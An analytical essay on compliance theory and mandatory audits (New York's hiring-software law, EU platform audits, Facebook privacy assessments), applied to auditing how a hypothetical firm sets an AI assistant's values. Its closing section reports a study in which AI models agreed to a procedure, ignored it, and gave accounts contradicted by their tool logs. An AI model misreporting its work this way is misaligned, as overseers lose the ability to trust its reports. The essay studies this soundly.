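The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in employment but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal staff evaluations, and came to regard having these structures as compliance. When employees sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to the structures. Judges mentioned them occasionally at first, then began to treat them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court, ruling on two harassment cases, made them part of a recognised defence. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

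*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more inclined to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee lacked clout, and when the legal theory behind the claim required them to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to examine who won, and found that employers did much better when judges relied on the structures without scrutinising them.

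A grievance procedure can be good evidence. Some procedures do resolve complaints, and employers that had one may have discriminated less, which would explain some of their wins in court. But the deferential judges didn't ask whether employees used the procedure or what happened to those who did.

Both of the conditions that encouraged deference are present at Norwell. No auditor can observe where a respondent's opinion came from, so the reviewer's certificate will look like the strongest evidence in the file. The people who would lose from a false certificate are members of the public who don't know it exists and have almost no clout.

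The parallel isn't exact. A judge also hears from the employee's lawyer, whereas an auditor Norwell hires hears mainly from Norwell. But an auditor may know enough about surveys to be harder to impress. A designer should also find out who will decide what counts as an adequate record. If Norwell and its rivals all adopt a two-page "influence assessment" before any regulator has written a standard, the regulator will probably base its standard on theirs.

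### Cheats and muddlers

Many companies don't fake compliance even when opacity would make it easy. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, asked why companies under the same pressure behave differently. They chose 17 multinationals in seven industries and grouped them so that each group had one company that consistently carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that did not. All 17 had published ethical codes and reported on their social and environmental performance. They held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and trade unionists.

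They found that companies failed in two ways. At a food company, an energy company and a mining company, the failure was deliberate. Outsiders had trouble seeing what these companies did, and the executives thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. All three had put the staff responsible for it in communications or corporate relations. An executive at the energy company described its attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

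At two technology companies and a chemicals company, nobody at headquarters seems to have set out to deceive anyone. Outsiders were fairly well informed, so deceiving them would have been difficult. But outsiders disagreed about what the companies owed society, as did the executives, and local managers did what seemed best to them. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought that even its headquarters staff knew too little about conditions there.

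Surprise inspections and penalties make sense for a company that is hiding something, but a company that is muddling through will probably respond by filling in more forms, because its managers still won't agree on what the rule is for. Such a company needs a clear purpose, someone at the centre with authority over the work, and training for the middle managers who have to do it. Agreement alone is not enough, since executives at another mining company in the study agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and did little. Crilly and colleagues also warn that aggressive campaigning can make executives think mainly about risk, and they may then comply only with the letter of a rule.

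The case of a second food company qualifies Wijen's account. Its industry was just as hard to see into, but the company did carry out its policies because its executives expected to gain from outsiders' trust. That trust was valuable because outsiders could not easily check its conduct themselves. An industry's opacity can therefore give an honest company a reason to let outsiders see what it does, if it thinks it has something to gain.

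Norwell's board could ask ten managers separately what the provenance record is for. If the lawyers say it protects Norwell in court and the engineers assumed it applied only to party politics, Norwell is likely to muddle. If everyone says it will look good in the press, and the values assurance office reports to the head of communications, the board should expect faking. But the evidence for these predictions is thin. The two routes account for only part of the failures in the study (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the interviews can't show whether the managers' attitudes caused their companies' conduct.

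### How staff come to want the record

Power's audit-trail model concerns the people who have to produce the records. An audit trail is a chain of documents for tracing a reported figure back to the event behind it, such as from a company's accounts to a receipt. Power calls the small records at the start of the chain primary traces and asks why people who find them crude end up wanting more of them.

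Power's example is a university researcher who receives an email from a chief executive saying that her published work has helped his company. She is proud of it but thinks little more about it. Then her university has to start reporting the impact of its research on the outside world, and her dean urges her to build a case study around the email. She thinks the idea is crude, because research benefits society indirectly, including through teaching, but she does it. This is Power's first stage, in which people comply because they must, and some cheat.

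In the second stage, record-keeping becomes routine. The researcher's case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues come to her for advice. People at this stage still criticise the records but would rather improve them than abolish them. By the third stage, she seeks emails like the first one and regards them as facts about how well her research is doing.

Power describes a contest between push, people's resistance to records that omit most of what they do, and pull, the attraction of seeing their performance confirmed in a form that everyone treats as fact. Repetition strengthens the pull. So does a good fit with existing work. Pilots seldom resist changes to their checklists, because pilots normally design them and use them to fly the plane. Fear of blame has a similar effect. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required American companies to show that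 their financial controls worked, and they documented those controls far beyond what the law demanded. Who keeps the records also matters. A powerful risk department can spread the habit of record-keeping through a company, while a diversity officer whose job amounts to half a day of training a year probably can't.

Norwell would probably move through the stages quickly. Its software already logs every training run, so much of the record would take staff no effort, and after any scandal everyone would want proof that they had followed the procedure. Engineers might complain at first that 54% does not capture a month of argument, and later suggest adding a confidence score. Within a year or two, they might choose which guidance to change based on how tidy the resulting record would be.

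That last step would be hard to spot because by then the staff are content, as pilots are with a good checklist. Before adopting the rule, the board could ask staff whether they can name a recent case in which a record they already keep, such as safety test scores, was fine but the decision was bad.

Power concedes that records can also give a value practical influence, so the process need not end badly. Companies treated Sarbanes–Oxley as a box-ticking exercise, yet it eventually let outsiders see and ask about internal controls. Norwell's record might do the same for the assistant's influence on its users, which nobody might otherwise be responsible for. Because the same stages can lead to either result, the model is fairer to record-keeping than Power's book was, but less useful as a forecast.

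### How firm the predictions are

Critics have long complained that Power's thesis is too loose to test. In *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) discussed its definition of audit and its notion of auditability, and considered how auditing could play a more positive role than Power allowed. Maltby also objects to the missing definition and alleges an "aversion to empirics". In 2003 Power urged researchers to concentrate on evidence of audit's negative consequences, a focus that makes them more likely to find such evidence. Christopher Hood and colleagues examined public sector management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined.

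Maltby also points out that the purpose of audits has varied with whose interests the auditor served. Small shareholders in the cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham used amateur auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers published. By the end of the century, professional auditors were selling their services to directors as protection against demanding investors. Someone planning an audit of Norwell would want to know which of these it resembled, and a theory that treats them as the same can't help with that.

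Her harshest suggestion is that the thesis expresses educated professionals' fury at having to account for themselves. Norwell's researchers may likewise call the provenance record an empty ritual because it is one, or because they dislike having their work checked. A designer can't tell which from the complaint alone.

Power has also questioned his own account. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* proposes the audit-trail model as the mechanism missing from the book, but Power illustrates its stages with a stylised story and does not test them. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks whether the thesis needs changing now that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. The thesis may well need changing for Norwell, where software writes many of the logs and no employee has to come to like producing them.

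None of these researchers studied a company setting an AI's values. Laws like New York City's, which requires bias audits of hiring software, come closer to a direct test. One prediction about Norwell is still firm, and it doesn't depend on sociology. Even an honest and careful reviewer cannot detect the opinion loop from a record that shows neither how staff found the respondents nor how much those people used the assistant. The other predictions are analogies, some with much better evidence than others.

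| What to find out before adopting the rule | Warning sign | What the warning rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person judging the record observe what it certifies? | She can see only that a procedure took place | The sample of 1,024 court opinions. Extending it from judges to auditors is an analogy |
| Who would object to a false record? | Only people who have no power or don't know about it | The same court opinions, with the same caution |
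| Does the rule fix one method for every case? | Staff could obey it and make the problem worse | Wijen's theory, and a comparison of four companies |
| What does the company expect to gain? | Only protection from criticism, in a field where it can hide | Patterns among 17 companies |
| Do managers agree on what the rule is for? | Their answers differ, and so do the public's demands | The same 17 companies |
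| How do the record-keepers behave? | A powerful unit that fears blame collects more than the rule requires | Power's model, which is untested |

Norwell could also test the draft rule before adopting it. The board would ask one employee to fill in the form for a consultation that never took place, and another to fill it in for a real consultation of people who use the assistant every day. If the reviewer passes the invented one, the rule will not stop anybody who wants to cheat. If she passes the real one, staff could follow the rule faithfully for years without finding out whether the assistant was shaping the answers.

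## What compulsory audits of digital systems have produced

Nobody has yet run a compulsory audit of how a company sets an AI's values, but regulators have required outside checks of hiring software, social media platforms, Facebook's privacy controls and a program that analyses DNA evidence. Most of these checks disappointed the people who studied them, though better audit design can partly avoid the problems they found.

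### New York City's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers programs that score, rank or screen applicants. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the software.

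The auditor's main task is to calculate a simple "impact ratio" from selection rates. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply fully.

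In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law.

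The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as software whose score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the rest. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets this definition, so two companies could use the same program and honestly reach opposite answers. Other employers may use no such software, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no report and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

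Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. Removing it may have been legally sensible, because a poor ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, whereas the fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day and applies only if the city detects the violation.

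### What the published audits could hide

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger sample, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Their more important finding concerns applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. About 83% of the audits had such applicants, and auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out the best and worst cases to see how much this could matter. Suppose a group had *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* other applicants gave no information. If all *x* belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if none of them were selected, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if all of them were.

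Suppose the example above also included 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would fall to 40/120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women who got through, the ratio would rise to 1. The reported 0.8 could therefore reflect a fairly serious disparity or none at all. Across the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

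Some audits had even less connection with real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not test the hiring software. Employers can also pool their data with that of other users of the same software, so a company may post an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring.

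Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses an audit to make itself or its product look better than the evidence warrants. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

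### Who checked the checkers

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Both writers work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

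The department had chosen its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so it inspected none that had published nothing. For other companies, it mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had reported, so the lack of evidence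 is partly a result of its own choices.

The law had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law may do most good by making employers discuss what their tools do. Nobody knows whether applicants are better off, since there is no requirement to publish how biased the human recruiters are.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

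The European Union's Digital Services Act removes doubt about who is covered, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to civic discourse, so the Act is a closer precedent for the opinion loop than a law about hiring. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

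The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, produced 17 of them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's. For the second round, a year later, it counts negative overall opinions for 19 of the 21 services that had published. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* finds that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions that year.

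Auditors were much less critical on systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found mostly positive opinions on Articles 34 and 35. Auditors checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

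*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) traces part of the problem to the standards auditors used. In the Facebook audit, EY copied the text of the law and took any definitions it needed from Facebook's management. EY's contract with Facebook excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook interpreted this as seven or more violations in a year, punishable by a 24-hour block in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts that definition can only check whether Facebook applies its own threshold.

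The auditors also avoided assessing the recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees. In its report on YouTube, EY states that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how these systems are designed, operated and monitored. EY explains that algorithms may not always work as intended, which Holznagel reasonably sees as a reason to examine them. In the auditors' defence, the Commission's detailed rules focus on how a platform assessed its risks, and require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has reasonable doubts. There is also no settled benchmark for how much harm to civic discourse is too much.

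Auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where an independent opinion would have been most useful. They followed guidance from their industry group and declined because the Commission was already investigating those services. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act.

Unlike the other firms, FTI Consulting, which audited X while the Commission was investigating the company, gave negative opinions on its handling of systemic risk. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors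 can be healthy, and some EU audit rules require it, but X's change removed the only negative opinions on systemic risk that any company had received.

Other researchers have questioned the evidence behind the opinions. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, identifies significant problems in how auditors of 19 services verified transparency practices, a simpler matter than civic discourse. The Act does let outsiders check platforms even when an audit is weak, because platforms must publish overlapping information in several places. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) uses this overlap to check Instagram's transparency reports against its entries in a public database, its risk assessment and its audit. New York, by contrast, has no central collection of audits.

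The third round of reports was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check all its users' ages, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Auditors can evidently judge the substance of a company's decision, and official guidelines should make this easier, but a negative opinion did not by itself change Pornhub's policy.

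These audits will soon reach an AI assistant. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function is now subject to the duties on risk assessment and independent audit. An auditor could therefore ask how the search function affects civic discourse. But the audit may well not cover a conversation about assisted dying in which ChatGPT never searches the web, although that conversation could influence the user just as much.

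### Facebook's privacy assessments

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered individual companies to undergo outside assessments after misconduct. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, under an order that required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out the assessments, and the one covering February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

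During that period, in December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app that had collected information about the people who took the quiz and their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Journalists and a whistleblower revealed the scale to the public in 2018, after the assessors had approved the controls.

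In an assessment of this kind, management describes its controls and the assessor tests whether the company operates them as described. If Facebook's control over outside developers consisted largely of terms they had agreed to, an assessor could test it by confirming that the terms existed and that developers had accepted them, without checking what developers did with the data.

The FTC's next order, announced in 2019 with a $5 billion penalty, requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that their breadth and significance posed substantial risks to the public. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed the FTC's case. The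 company went from a clean report to a critical one after the FTC stopped letting it supply most of the evidence, but the new order changed many things at once, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the rule on evidence.

### A DNA program that had passed its tests

A system can pass a proper review and still surprise its reviewers, as software used in criminal trials did. New York City's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. A state commission approved it in 2010 after the laboratory submitted validation studies.

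In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the program's source code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams. He found a function that dropped some of the data from the calculation in certain cases. The laboratory had added the function after the commission approved the program, and had not mentioned it in its published account of the method. The change may have made little difference in most cases. The laboratory stood by its results and moved to another program in 2017.

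### Faults that would recur in an audit of AI values

| Compulsory check | Who or what was covered | Standard applied | Main evidence | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Employers decided for themselves | A ratio with no pass mark | Applicant data, often incomplete and sometimes invented | Little from the city, but a risk of lawsuits for those who published |
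| European audits of systemic risk | Named services, with gaps during investigations | Often the platform's own definitions | Documents about procedure | X rejected the findings and changed auditor |
| Facebook's assessments before 2019 | One named company | Whether controls worked as management described them | Management's account, and tests of it | The assessors reported no serious fault; the FTC acted after the scandal |
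| New York DNA program | An earlier version of the program | Validation studies | The laboratory's own studies, until a court opened the code | The laboratory defended its results and later replaced the program |

Norwell's safeguard would have the same problem with scope as New York's hiring law. It covers changes on "a contested moral question", and Norwell's staff decide what that means. If they classify the new guidance on assisted dying as a change of tone, nobody will write a provenance record and no auditor will notice that it is missing. Wright and colleagues would define the hiring law's scope by what the software produces, regardless of how an employer says it uses the result. A rule for Norwell could similarly cover any change that alters the assistant's answers to a published list of questions. It could also require a signed statement whenever Norwell trains a new version and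 considers no record necessary, since an auditor can do very little without a statement to test.

Missing data would be at least as serious a problem as in hiring. Norwell's majority disappears if the assistant won over 200 of the respondents. If 200 supporters left blank a question about whether they had discussed assisted dying with the assistant, those blanks alone would be enough to undo the result in the worst case, where the assistant had won over all of them. If it had won over only one in ten of the people who left the question blank, it would take 2,000 blanks. An auditor should report both figures, and Norwell should have to publish the number of blanks.

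Norwell might also define its own test, as Facebook did. Its rules could say that the assistant "influenced" a respondent only if she consulted it while filling in the survey. The reviewer could apply that definition perfectly and miss everyone who had talked to the assistant the week before. The later Facebook order suggests the partial remedy of requiring the auditor to collect evidence independently, for instance by telephoning respondents. The DNA case suggests a smaller precaution, that the record should identify the exact version of the assistant it covers, because Norwell may retrain it the month after the auditor leaves.

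Enforcement through complaints would fail more completely than in New York. A rejected applicant knows she didn't get the job, but someone whose opinion shifted after a few conversations with an assistant has no reason to think anything happened to her. The regulator would therefore have to choose which companies to investigate, including those that have filed nothing. It would also need to punish a missing or false record more heavily than an honest record of a bad consultation, or Norwell's lawyers will give the same advice as the employers' lawyers.

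The lack of a benchmark is the hardest fault to repair by redrafting. The Commission could tell platforms what it expected on children's safety because people broadly agree that children should not be on a pornography site. There is no agreed limit on how much an AI may influence the public before the public's opinion stops counting as evidence. Until a regulator sets one, Norwell's auditor will have to choose a limit and defend it, or use Norwell's.

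## Checking whether the records match what was done

Facebook's assessors and the European platforms' auditors relied heavily on what the companies told them. To find policy-practice decoupling, an auditor has to compare a company's records with evidence that its compliance staff did not produce. At Norwell, that could be a survey firm's own data, the computer's log of a training run, or the trained assistant itself. Financial auditors have long made these comparisons in two directions.

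### From the record to the event, and from the event to the record

An auditor can pick an entry in a company's accounts and look for evidence of the event behind it. If the accounts list a payment for 40 chairs, she looks for the invoice, the delivery note and perhaps the chairs. This finds false entries. To find omissions, she can pick a delivery note from the warehouse and check that the purchase appears in the accounts. Guides for accounting students, such as PastPaperHero's, call the first procedure vouching and the second tracing. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists the matching objectives as occurrence (the events in the accounts happened) and completeness (the accounts include every event they should).

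Neither procedure can replace the other. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, describes a manager reviewing 40 invoices, each matched to its paperwork, while another invoice sits in somebody's inbox. That invoice was never entered in the accounts, so the auditor could not have selected it, even in a sample of 400 entries.

Suppose Norwell keeps a decision log with 400 entries, one for each change to the assistant's values over the past year. The entry on assisted dying records a survey of 5,000 people in February, the reviewer's approval on 3 March, and a first training run on 10 March.

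Starting from the log, the auditor gets the raw responses and their dates directly from the survey firm, not through Norwell. She counts the answers and calls a few dozen respondents to confirm that they took part. A second team in Gujarat, India, did a similar check when it went back to factories to re-measure pollution that auditors had already reported. Then she looks up when the assistant's training on the new guidance began. If it began on 20 February, the log entry is false. She should also check that the reviewer was at work on 3 March.

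She starts with the trained model and ignores the log at first. She asks the January and June releases of Norwell's assistant the same 200 moral questions, 50 times each. On assisted dying, the January version takes a side in 2 of 50 answers and the June version in 47, and the log has an entry for that change. But the number of answers telling users to report a relative who is cheating on benefits also rises, from 6 of 50 to 38, and the log has no entry for that.

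At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, she should expect about ten of the 200 questions to be flagged by chance even if Norwell changed nothing. She should therefore ask the flagged questions again before accusing anyone. A jump from 6 to 38 would almost certainly appear again.

Norwell's engineers may have trained the assistant to give the new advice on purpose and left this out of the log. Or the advice may be a side effect of training the assistant on something else, such as examples of honest conduct. A side effect would not be evidence of dishonesty, but the assistant would still be giving millions of people moral advice that nobody at Norwell chose. The log should have an entry for the new advice either way.

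This test finds changes only in the subjects she thinks to ask about, and it fails if Norwell has deleted the January version. She can also check the computing bills. Training a large model takes a lot of computer time, and the people who bill Norwell for it have no reason to care what the assistant says about benefit fraud. If the bills show a large training run in April and the log has no entry that month, she can ask Norwell about the discrepancy.

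### What a clean sample can show

Vouching is slow, so the auditor checks a sample. Suppose she draws 60 of the 400 entries at random and finds none false. If 5% of the log were false, each draw would have a 95% chance of landing on a true entry, and the chance of drawing 60 true entries in a row would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

The exact figure is a little lower, about 3.6%, because she never draws the same entry twice. So she can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 entries are false.

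She can't be confident that all of them are true. If four were false, she would miss all four slightly more than half the time, and she would have to check about 210 entries to reduce that risk to 5%. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every false entry she draws. If she spots only half of them, and 5% of the entries are false, her chance of finding none rises to 0.975^60, or 22%. She may learn more by carefully checking ten entries with the survey firm than by looking briefly at Norwell's own paperwork for 60.

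Most log entries will probably concern small matters, such as how warmly the assistant greets people. If only 12 entries concern contested moral questions, there is about a one in seven chance that a random sample of 60 will include none of them. The auditor can avoid this by checking all 12 and sampling the rest. She also has to draw the sample herself, since a manager who picks the entries will pick good ones.

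Checking a sample of entries can't reveal missing ones, however large the sample is. It also can't show whether staff wrote a true entry to justify a decision they had already made. Suppose Norwell's head of product decided in January that the assistant would support legalising assisted dying. Staff then held an honest survey in February, reported the 54% accurately and trained the assistant in March. Every date and number in the record would be correct, even though the survey didn't influence the decision.

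To catch this, the auditor needs evidence of what staff intended before they saw the result. Emails and early drafts may help. She can also look at the proposals that failed. If Norwell consulted the public on 12 changes and went ahead with all 12, the consultations may have had no effect on its decisions, though staff might simply have proposed changes they expected to be popular. It would be better if Norwell gave the auditor a dated statement before each survey saying which result would make it drop the change. Staff could still choose a threshold they expected to meet, but they couldn't change it afterwards.

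### Errors nobody intended

No one seems to have published an audit of how accurately AI developers record where their models' values came from. The closest large body of evidence concerns a simpler fact about origins, a dataset's licence, which sets the terms on which others may use it.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. They looked up each dataset's licence in its creators' papers and web pages, then compared it with the label on three websites where developers look for data. They sorted the licences into those allowing commercial use, non-commercial use or only academic use, with a further category for datasets with no licence they could find. The label matched their finding for 43% of the datasets on GitHub, 35% on Hugging Face and 54% on Papers with Code.

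The GitHub figures show why an auditor needs to test in both directions. GitHub had a label for only 519 of the datasets, and every label allowed commercial use. An auditor who vouched those labels would have found 58 datasets whose creators had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use, and another 112 with no licence that the researchers could find. But vouching would have missed the other 1,339 datasets, for which GitHub gave no licence. The researchers found licences for 881 of these, including 374 with restrictions, which is more than six times the number of restricted datasets with false labels.

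Mahari and colleagues think the over-generous labels arose largely because people who uploaded information mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. Their findings are also a best effort, since they relied on what creators reported about their datasets.

Errors like these can also spread from datasets to models and applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. About 62% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Among chains where every item had a licence, the application kept the dataset's permissive terms 95.1% of the time, but kept each type of licence that imposed real obligations less than 7% of the time. One popular model, used by 1,656 applications, has a permissive label. Of the 21 datasets its makers say they trained it on, nine have no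 declared licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

The problem was concentrated, which helps auditors. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for almost 90% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite licence that its training data lacked. But the study could include only models with declared training data, which make up just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the rest are better or worse.

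In an earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for the documents meant to support permissive licence labels. These licences normally require anyone who passes on the material to include the full licence text, but it was missing from 96.5% of the datasets that claimed such a licence. A label is easy to add, and apparently few people ask for the supporting document.

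Values records could become misleading in the same way. Norwell's survey firm might report that 54% of 5,000 people recruited through the assistant's app supported the change. The provenance record might shorten this to "54% of respondents", and next year's record might cite it as "established public support". Nobody would have lied, but the crucial detail of how the respondents were recruited would be gone. An auditor should follow each citation back to the original survey, even when the cited record has already passed an audit.

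Most people who label datasets are not preparing for an audit, and a developer facing a fine would presumably take more care. The comparison is still worrying, because a licence is much easier to look up than a company's reason for adopting a moral view.

### Answers that no member of the public wrote

A record of public input can also be false because the public did not write it. Some people who take part in paid surveys let an AI answer for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 said they had seen answers written by AI. They mostly recognised these by their style or by nearly identical text from several workers. The figure is rough, because researchers would miss a good AI answer and might mistake a dull human answer for an AI one.

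More than half of the 44 researchers excluded such answers, and others labelled them or analysed them separately. But 13.6% kept some in their data without any special treatment, and a reader of the finished study would have no way to tell.

These answers can skew results as well as add noise. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that AI answers to surveys are less varied and more positive than people's, and closer to some political views than others. In one earlier experiment, researchers blocked copying and pasting and showed the questions as images. This reduced the estimated use of AI but did not end it.

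At Norwell, this would shorten the opinion loop. A respondent who is tired of the survey could ask the assistant what to put, and its view would go into the results under her name without having changed her mind. If 400 of the 2,700 supporting answers came about this way, removing those 400, which are 8% of the survey, would leave 2,300 on each side. The rate may well be lower for a simple vote, because the research above mainly concerns written answers and ticking a box takes less effort than asking a chatbot, although an AI agent filling in surveys for money can also tick boxes.

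Norwell and the survey firm could both be honest and still have this problem. The auditor's telephone calls would only confirm that the respondents exist, so she should also ask them to explain their answers. Someone who voted to legalise assisted dying but can't recall the survey mentioning it probably didn't take the survey herself. Repeating the survey face to face with a smaller group would also help. A sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, too wide to tell 54% from an even split, but 1,500 people would reduce it to about 2.5 points. However, people may be more guarded about death when talking to a stranger in person.

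### When AI writes the paperwork

Because detailed records took effort to invent, they used to be some evidence, though weak, that the work had been done. An employee might need most of an afternoon to fake the minutes of a three-hour meeting, with objections, replies and somebody leaving early. Faking minutes for 400 decisions would have taken Norwell more work than holding some of the meetings. An AI system can now write all 400 sets in a morning. Staff who did hold the meetings will probably also use AI to write them up, so an auditor can't treat machine-written minutes as a sign of fraud.

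The AI may also be reporting on its own work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what AI models wrote about following a procedure with the tool-call log, an automatic record of every action a model takes, such as opening a file. In one experiment, six models were supposed to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool for processing many at once. Under the plainest wording of the instructions, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then ignored it each time.

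The problem was less severe than the study's title suggests. Shin reports that the plainest instruction was just "check these files". When the instructions explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, though GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 rarely did. In another experiment, a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. Shin is the study's only author, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

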